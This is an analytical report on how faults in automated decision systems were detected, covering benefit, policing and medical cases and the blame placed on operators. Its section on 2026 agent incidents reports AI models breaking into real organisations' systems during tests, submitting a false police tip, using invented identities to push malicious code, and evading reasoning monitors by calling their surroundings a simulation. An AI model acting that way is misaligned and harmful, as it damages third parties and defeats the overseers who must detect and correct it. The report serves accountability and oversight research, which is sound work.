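MiDAS offers something rare, which is a comparison between decisions the computer made alone and decisions in which a person took part. The published figures look inconsistent because they cover different groups of cases:

| Fraud findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|
| Computer alone, partial review (December 2016) | 93% |
| Computer alone, final review of 40,195 findings (2017) | 85% |
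| Begun by the computer, then referred to an investigator, final review of 22,589 findings (2017) | 44% |

The first figure, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only some of the automatic cases. The other two, which are the ones to compare, come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

Fraud findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong as those the computer made alone. If investigators had achieved the same error rate on the computer's cases, Michigan would have made about 16,500 fewer false findings of fraud. But the agency didn't assign cases at random, and it may have referred stronger or harder cases to investigators.

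The figures may also understate what investigators did. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so the table omits successes in which an investigator looked at a case and dropped it.

Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for a process with a trained person in it. An interim report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), explains much of it. By May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 findings with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had come from averaging wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Averaging therefore led to the reversal of about a third of the rechecked findings. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something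 new.

The investigators seem to have corrected many individual mistakes while applying the agency's mistaken rule. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power over each case but little or none over the rule. More investigators would have reduced the number of wrong findings without ending the main fault.

In most reversed cases, according to the state, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The accusation of fraud was wrong, and so was the penalty that came with it. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to an explainer from the University of Michigan (2024).

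### When reviewers couldn't see why the system flagged a case

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, introduced a "risk classification model" in 2013. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave each application points on several dozen factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. It learned from past applications, so the more a new one resembled those that officials had classified as incorrect, the higher its score.

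The system automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to an official, an arrangement usually described as having a human in the loop. The official could label an applicant a fraudster but was not told why the score was high. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected an application, so a family had already lost that income when the review began.

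Reviewers in this position can easily come to believe that a biased model works. Suppose 8,000 Dutch citizens and 2,000 other residents apply, and 10% of each group make a mistake. The model sends 5% of the Dutch citizens and 15% of the others to an official:

| | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistakes | 800 | 200 |
| Sent to an official | 400 | 300 |
| Mistakes the official finds | 40 | 30 |

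Non-citizens make 20% of all mistakes but 43% of those the officials find. An official who keeps a careful tally would conclude that non-citizens make a disproportionate share of the mistakes. If the model is then trained on the officials' findings, it will learn the same pattern, because the evidence against that pattern is in the applications that nobody reviewed.

Officials at the authority could also reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

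The software misled the officials, but they were also at fault, because they searched for nationalities themselves. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the authority investigated all 6,047 applicants who had it. Because these reviewers shared the model's bias, more review by the same people would probably not have exposed it.

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the harshness of the benefits system could push people into serious debt, but their warnings were not about the model in particular. The scandal became public in 2018, about five years after the model's introduction. The Dutch Data Protection Authority documented the model's use of citizenship in July 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The fault in the model therefore probably took longer to detect than the fault in the rules.

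By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims. Nobody knows how many of them the model had selected, and Amnesty International doesn't attribute all of the harm to it.

### When reviewers rarely changed the score

Police in Spain have used VioGén since 2007 to estimate how likely a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner is to suffer more of it. An officer asks her questions, and the software uses her answers to assign a risk level. Officers occasionally check on her discreetly if her risk is at the lowest levels, and may give her an alarm button if it is at the highest.

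An officer who thinks the danger is greater can raise the risk level by hand. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study that found officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk*, an outside audit, concludes from the same percentage that officers in effect leave the decision to the algorithm.

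The 5% figure alone doesn't support that conclusion, because it would be the same if VioGén were right 95% of the time and officers corrected every error. But if the system were wrong in 100 cases out of 1,000, officers who changed 50 scores could correct at most half the errors. Checking whether officers changed the right scores would require comparing both the changed and unchanged scores with what happened to the women afterwards.

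*An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*, a New York Times investigation that The Star (2024) republished, found that the Spanish government had released no comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm. Eticas had offered a free and confidential audit several times since 2018, and the ministry welcomed the idea but did not act on it.

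Only 35% of the women in the Eticas audit knew their own risk score, so most couldn't object if the system wrongly rated their risk as low. Families in Allegheny County likewise couldn't dispute scores that they never saw.

There is no start date for any fault in VioGén and no reliable count of people harmed. Even a well-calibrated system will give low scores to some women who are later attacked, so a killing after a low score does not by itself show a defect. Showing one would take data on many cases, which only the ministry has. VioGén belongs with the cases in which human review was nominal, though the evidence is weaker than in the Dutch case. The system may have no serious fault, or it may have had one since 2007.

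### When good doctors made a weak model look better

The Epic Sepsis Model is harder to classify. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. A doctor or nurse who received an alert was supposed to examine the patient and decide what to do. They had far more information about the patient than the score, so this review was more substantial than in the Dutch and Spanish systems.

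*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The researchers measured the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

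The model raised an alert for 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Of the 843 it detected, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to find one with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

Sánchez notes that routine use of the sepsis model had not revealed its poor calibration, meaning that its predicted risks didn't match how often patients had sepsis. A false alarm gives doctors little reason to suspect a fault, because any screening tool produces some. A miss is even harder to notice, because a doctor who recognises sepsis herself treats the patient, and nothing prompts her to record that the software gave no alert.

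Doctors' own decisions also made the model look more accurate. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. If a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score could rise, and a later check would count this as a good prediction.

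A second study from the university supports this account. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% when they used only earlier data. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect some of the data encode clinicians' own suspicions.

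The doctors' skill affected the scores and made the model appear more accurate. This is close to masking, but it differs from the Allegheny County case, where staff may have hidden a fault by rejecting wrong scores. Better reporting by individual doctors would have helped only a little, because the evidence was in the timing of thousands of orders and scores.

The delay lasted about three years, from the model's release in 2018 to the study's publication in June 2021. Much of it was avoidable, because the hospital stays that exposed the problem ran from December 2018 to October 2019, so the necessary records existed some 20 months before publication. No one has established how many patients the weak model harmed. Many of the 1,709 it missed presumably got prompt treatment anyway, so they should not all be counted as harmed.

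The doctors did review patients, so calling their review nominal would stretch the second category. But hardly anyone reviewed the model, and a hospital can easily mistake reviewing patients for reviewing the model.

### When officials already knew

Legal advice identified Robodebt's averaging as unlawful while it was still a proposal. The Department of Human Services set out the plan in June 2014, and the Department of Social Services asked for legal advice on it. The advice, received that November, was that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the advice on to Human Services at the time. But on 16 January 2015 Human Services sent its own minister, Marise Payne, a brief that mentioned a possible need to change the law.

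Some officials had therefore identified the central defect before the first pilot began. Later warnings were just as specific. In numerous individual appeals, tribunal members struck down debts that relied on averaging, and several oversight agencies made inquiries, but the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The larger problem from 2015 to 2019 was how officials responded to a fault that others had already found for them, rather than a delay in detecting it.

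The Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting software in branches in 1999, and it sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to declare their accounts correct to keep trading, and then had to make up the missing money. They could see the total on the screen but not the software errors behind it. About 1,000 people were convicted based on Horizon's figures.

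Sir Wyn Williams, the chair of the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, knew of bugs before the national rollout. He also found that senior Post Office staff knew, or at the very least should have known, that the system could make errors, while the Post Office continued to maintain that the system's data was accurate. A High Court judgment publicly established the defects in December 2019, two decades after installation began.

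### Errors that looked like savings

Human review is one possible reason these faults lasted, but money may be a better one. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The Dutch tax authority had to recover enough from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection, which Amnesty International calls a perverse incentive. Australia's government praised Robodebt as a technological triumph.

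In each of these schemes, a false accusation brought in money and so counted as a success until someone overturned it. A sudden jump in fraud findings should make a manager suspect the software, but it is much easier to conclude that the software has uncovered a lot of fraud. The previous section's model of detection delay omits this problem because it assumes that ten signals are enough to make someone act.

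### How the cases bear on the two claims

The cases without reviewers count against a simple version of the claim that human review delays detection, because reviewers can't have hidden errors in decisions they never saw. Michigan's automatic decisions ended sooner than the other faults, as one would expect if unfiltered errors attract attention, but Robodebt ran for almost three years after the criticism became heavy. The lower error rate of Michigan's investigators is also the best evidence in this group for restoring human review.

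The Dutch case fits the claim better. Officials handled the flagged applications for years without the information they needed to recognise the model's bias, and their findings could have reinforced it. It is unclear whether the fault would have come out sooner without these officials. Penalties might then have been automatic, as in Michigan, harming more families and perhaps causing a scandal earlier.

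In Horizon and much of Robodebt, the problem was that people ignored warnings, not that faults were detected late. More alert reviewers would have sent more warnings to the same people, who would have ignored those too. There was nobody outside the organisation who would receive the warnings and could force a response.

Accountability was slow in all three kinds, including where no one reviewed the system's output before it affected the public. Reviewers may blur accountability, but organisations can evidently blur it without them. People in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its investigation of six people referred by the Royal Commission, more than eleven years after the first legal advice.

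### What has changed since

Michigan and Australia have both put more weight on human judgment. Since August 2015, only trained staff in Michigan have decided whether a claimant committed fraud. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) says the agency later chose a $78 million replacement for its claims system, and that data will be easier to extract from the new system. Easier access to data may matter as much as the trained staff, given how many wrong findings the investigators let through.

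Australia's government accepted, fully or in principle, all 56 recommendations that Services Australia counts from the Robodebt Royal Commission. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission asked for a body to monitor automated decisions. Another recommendation would stop the software from automatically removing a marker that identifies a benefit recipient as vulnerable, and would require staff to speak to the person first.

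The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wrongly accused, but the scheme soon ran into long delays. The government has also opened a public register of its algorithms, as Amnesty International had recommended. Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* reports that Spain has announced significant updates to the programme. In 2024, the British Parliament passed a law quashing Horizon convictions in bulk.

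Epic released a new version of its model in 2022, with a different definition of sepsis and the option to adjust the model to each hospital's data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, so most alerts were still false.

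The improvement also depends on how one evaluates the model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found an area under the curve of 0.86 for the new version when it evaluated each patient's stay as a whole, but 0.62 when it evaluated each prediction separately. The second measure is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on a score.

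The repair has spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the critical study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model. Even after a fault is recognised, patients remain exposed to it until their own hospital replaces the software.

The table compares the six systems. "First known warning" means the earliest warning on the public record, and there may have been earlier ones inside the organisations.

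| System and kind | Fault began | First known warning | Public recognition | People affected | What the person was meant to do | What the person could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt: review removed, and fault known | Early 2015 | Legal advice, November 2014 | Late 2016; averaging ended November 2019 | Nearly 400,000 | Little; recipients had to disprove debts | Recipients saw the debt and needed old payslips |
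| MiDAS: review removed in most cases | October 2013 | Lawyers saw appeals rise, date unclear | August 2015 | About 40,000 | Investigate the cases referred to them | The case file, including averaged wages |
| Dutch benefits model: review nominal | 2013 | Advisory bodies, 2016, on the wider system | 2018 | 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, not all because of the model | Check high-scoring applications | The application, but no reason for the score |
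| VioGén: review apparently nominal | No fault date established | Outside audit offers from 2018 | Press investigation, 2024 | Unknown | Raise the risk level if it seemed too low | The woman's answers and the score, but not the formula |
| Epic Sepsis Model: patients reviewed, model not | 2018 | None public before outside validation | June 2021 | Unknown | Examine the patient after an alert | The patient and the score, but not the overall miss rate |
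| Horizon (not AI): fault known | 1999 | Supplier's staff, before the national rollout | High Court judgment, December 2019 | About 1,000 convicted, and many more lost money | Declare the branch accounts correct | The shortfall, but not the software errors |

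## How were failures of AI agents discovered in 2025 and 2026, and by whom?

The software that runs an AI agent usually logs every step the agent takes, so investigators can date a failure far more precisely than they could with Robodebt or MiDAS. But in several of the best-documented agent failures of 2026, nobody read the logs for weeks or months.

Two organisations disclosed these failures: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. All the failures happened during testing or internal use.

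| What happened | When | Who noticed | Time to notice | Whom the organisation told | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during security tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, 24 July | About three months or more for the earliest | Test partner and victims, 27 July; public, 30 July | An open internet connection, and later the models' conduct too |
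| A Claude model broke into another organisation's systems in a similar test | January 2026 | Anthropic, August | About seven months | Affected parties; public, 9 September | An open internet connection, with the model's conduct still under study |
| A Claude model sent the police a false tip | 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September | 72 days | Police, 7 October; public, 9 October | The model's conduct, under instructions that didn't rule out forms |
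| Agents targeted real people and organisations during an AISI test | 25–28 July 2026 | AISI's security team, 28 July | Up to three days | GitHub and other affected parties; public, 4 August | The agents' persistence and AISI's own test design |

### Months in the logs

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the attack lasted five days. The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

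According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began searching its cybersecurity test runs on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents among 141,006 runs. In each, a Claude model had reached the real internet and broken into a real organisation's systems.

The search took about a day, so the evidence can't have been very hard to find, and the delay came mostly from nobody looking for it. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular, the company that built the tests, could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

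Anthropic reached two of the three victims, and they hadn't detected the intrusion either. In the earlier model of detection delay, complaints from the people affected would eventually have exposed a fault, but in this case none came.

One incident did trigger an outside safeguard. A Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 systems had installed it. The removal limited the damage, but it didn't fix the test's open internet connection, which Anthropic and Irregular still didn't know about.

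Anthropic's first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out some test records that turned out to involve internet access. Staff found these records in August only because they were collecting material for an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic disclosed the break-in in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the session ended only when the model exhausted its token budget, a cap on how much text it can process.

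### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe actions on real websites, such as bypassing a fee to access data. The best-documented case began late on 18 July, when the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form with an invented sighting. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

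The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to report it. Faster reporting alone would have helped only slightly, though nine days is a long time to leave police unaware of false evidence in their records.

The order of Anthropic's search explains some of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that started in July with cybersecurity tests, where Anthropic looked for the most severe incidents before widening the search to milder ones. Starting with the most dangerous tests makes sense, but it leaves failures in apparently harmless work until last.

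The police were unlikely to find the tip themselves. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it marked as spam in the site's records, only after Anthropic called them. Nobody had forwarded it to them. The spam label spared detectives a false lead, but it also meant that none of them had a reason to ask who had sent the tip. This resembles masking, except that a filter, rather than a person, may have corrected the error.

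Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its October report to "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. For the police tip, it also cites a gap in the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. Whoever wrote the instructions is partly responsible for that gap. But a person given the same list would probably have known not to invent evidence in a murder case, so the model's training matters too.

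### The open connection and the models' conduct

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed over six weeks. On 30 July it blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It considered this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend.

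A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported two problems with the models' behaviour in addition to the security failure. In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

For the September assessment, researchers ran experiments to separate the effects of the misconfigured setting from the models' conduct. They restarted the models from points partway through the original logs, changed the evidence the models saw, and recorded whether the attacks continued.

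- With *Claude Mythos 5*, the model that uploaded the package to PyPI, stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- *Claude Opus 4.7* had identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway. It did so much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- *An unreleased research model* had stopped by itself in the original run once it recognised that the target was real. In most of the reruns it continued, so the good outcome may have been luck.

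Clearer signs of a real target did not stop Mythos 5, so the open connection does not seem to fully explain its behavior. The results suggest that better instructions might have been enough for Opus 4.7, but that Mythos 5 also needed different training.

Both companies are responsible for the test setup. Irregular built the environments, Anthropic used them, and neither checked every route to the internet carefully enough. Anthropic also set no limits in its prompts on where the models could search. Anthropic is responsible for the models' conduct because it trained them, and courts and regulators cannot hold a model accountable.

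Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the break-ins. Even with the connection open, a model that stopped at the first good evidence that its target was real would have prevented much of the harm. Neither failure excuses the other, since either safeguard could have helped on its own. But the explanation given first affects whom people question. A reader of the July account might ask how two companies misunderstood each other, while a reader of the September account would also ask how Anthropic trains its models.

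Anthropic is still largely investigating itself. It has agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI's incident partly tests Anthropic's first explanation, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, so the same model behaved badly even though no one had left a connection open by mistake.

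In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, refused. AISI investigated and found that no real-world harm resulted.

Human-in-the-loop review worked in this case. The maintainer could block the code, had reason to know the project well and didn't depend on the agent to get any work done. Users of coding agents are in a weaker position because each refusal delays work they want finished. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command. One success doesn't show how often maintainers would catch such attempts, and AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

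The maintainer protected the project, but AISI learned of the problem when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. The agents' unsanctioned actions had begun up to three days earlier, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the test could have caught them sooner.

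A maintainer who wanted to warn the responsible organisation would have had trouble finding it, because the agent was posing as several other people. PyPI and the Philadelphia police faced the same difficulty. A radiologist who finds a bleed that the software missed knows which hospital runs that software, but someone who stops an unknown agent may only be able to report it to the website where it appeared. Outsiders can therefore prevent a good deal of harm without shortening the detection delay.

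AISI attributed much of the agents' conduct to its own choices. It had allowed open internet access and hadn't reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. AISI adds that the prompt error doesn't fully explain the conduct, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly. Out-Law notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

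### Oversight saturation

Reading every log would have exposed these failures sooner, but agents can produce more than people can read. When agents act faster than the people responsible for them can review, a condition called oversight saturation, additional actions go unreviewed or get less attention.

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a careful reviewer needs a minute for each, so she can check 60 an hour. Her organisation has four options, none of them attractive:

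| What the organisation does | What follows |
|---|---|
| Makes the agent wait for approval | The agent works at a fifth of its normal speed |
| Has her read every action in order while the agent continues | After a ten-hour run, 2,400 actions are unread, and she reaches the last one 40 hours late |
| Has her read a random fifth of the actions | She has a 20% chance of seeing any particular harmful action |
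| Has her keep up with everything | She has 12 seconds for each action |

With ten such agents, she would have just over a second per action, so her approval would be a formality even if she were never tired or complacent. The rate of 300 actions an hour is invented, but the run lengths are realistic for unattended work, since the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

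Random sampling is more likely to catch long sequences of misconduct than single acts. If a run contains five recognisably harmful actions, a reviewer who reads a random fifth of the log has a 67% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). With ten such actions, the chance rises to 89%. A sample might reveal a sustained attack like the one in AISI's test, but it probably wouldn't reveal a single false tip on a police form.

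After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, far too many for people to read. A first automated pass selected 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. A person spending five minutes on each of the 9.2 million would need about 380 years of full-time work.

Software therefore has to do most of the reading, but it can make the same mistakes as a human reader. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after it has acted, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July when they treated what the models wrote as good evidence of what the models believed.

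Other monitors did better in the same tests. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, and that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. It describes a live classifier that blocks a suspected escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. That person reviews a few alarms instead of every action, which eases the overload on reviewers as long as the classifier detects the actions that matter.

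### Incidents missing from the record

An agent's failure enters the public record only if somebody notices it, traces it to an organisation and discloses it. Where no law requires a report, the organisation decides whether to disclose the failure. Known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents fail.

The failures discovered so far are also a poor guide to how long failures stay hidden, because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet. Suppose ten faults begin on 1 January, and one is discovered at the end of each month from January to October. At the end of June, the six known faults have an average delay of 3.5 months, but the average for all ten is 5.5 months. Both figures leave out any fault that nobody ever discovers.

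None of the failures in the table dates from 2025, but that is weak evidence that agents behaved better then. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025 but began its large retrospective review only in July 2026. AISI is also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

Anthropic's second search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity, which gives some reassurance about the company's record. This would suggest that few serious cases remain if the two searches had been likely to miss different things. But both relied on AI to judge what the transcripts showed, so they may have missed the same incidents through common-mode error. The first pass of the second search would also have discarded any transcript without visible signs of internet access.

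Failure rates from different organisations aren't comparable either. AISI found unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic's July search found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI had given internet access to agents attempting one very hard challenge, whereas Anthropic searched a much broader collection of tests. Both had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of the models, so neither rate applies to ordinary use. Anthropic gave no rate for the milder actions in its October report. Rijo points out that the report omits both the number of incidents found and the number of transcripts reviewed.

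Disclosure can also make a careful organisation look worse than a careless one, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will have more known incidents than one that never looks. Developers may also benefit from publicising incidents. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the new models were. Anthropic would have had little reason to advertise the months of delay it admitted, but developers do choose what to publish and when.

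Outside testers can reduce this dependence on developers only if they can access the models. AISI's discovery concerned Mythos 5. In September, the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

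## Who is blamed when the fault comes to light?

When an automated system fails in public, the blame often falls on whoever was operating it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this happens even to operators who had limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by making the operator absorb the blame. She thinks this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

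Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. But she thinks these perceptions can appear in official accident reports, and can discourage people who come to blame themselves for an accident from using their legal rights.

### A reactor and an airliner

In March 1979, two workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off water that helped cool the reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not supply water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and thought there was too much water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

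Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made the accident worse. But Elish argues that other people's decisions had put them in a bad position. The designers had built a control room that gave misleading information, and the managers had kept the reactor running even though the pipe had caused trouble for weeks.

Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down, and the aircraft stalled. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off the alarm. Airbus already knew these sensors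 could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

Elish thinks certification rules encourage blaming the pilot. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a crash results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame.

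Elish also describes a case that went differently, involving a computerised radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display indicated to the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had spent months studying the causes and had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form straight after a highly publicised accident.

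That would mean a long detection delay sometimes protects operators, but it didn't protect the sub-postmasters who used the Post Office's Horizon software. The software's errors stayed hidden while the accounting shortfalls they caused were visible immediately, so for two decades the only available explanation was that the sub-postmasters were at fault. Delay probably protects an operator only if the harm stays hidden too.

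Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they can't show how often operators take more than their share of blame. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person in it, was on the loop, meaning that the software drove and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

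In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing the driver's seat.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
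| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looking down |
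| About 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The software detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, which would have taken 2.1 seconds under full braking. But it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

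Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second pause before braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it gave the operator no warning during that second. By the end of the pause, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

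The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate British test on a closed course also found that the standard car would avoid the collision or slow considerably.

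Vasquez's phone had been streaming a television show since before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such use. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers later said she was instead looking at a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

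### What investigators and prosecutors decided

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

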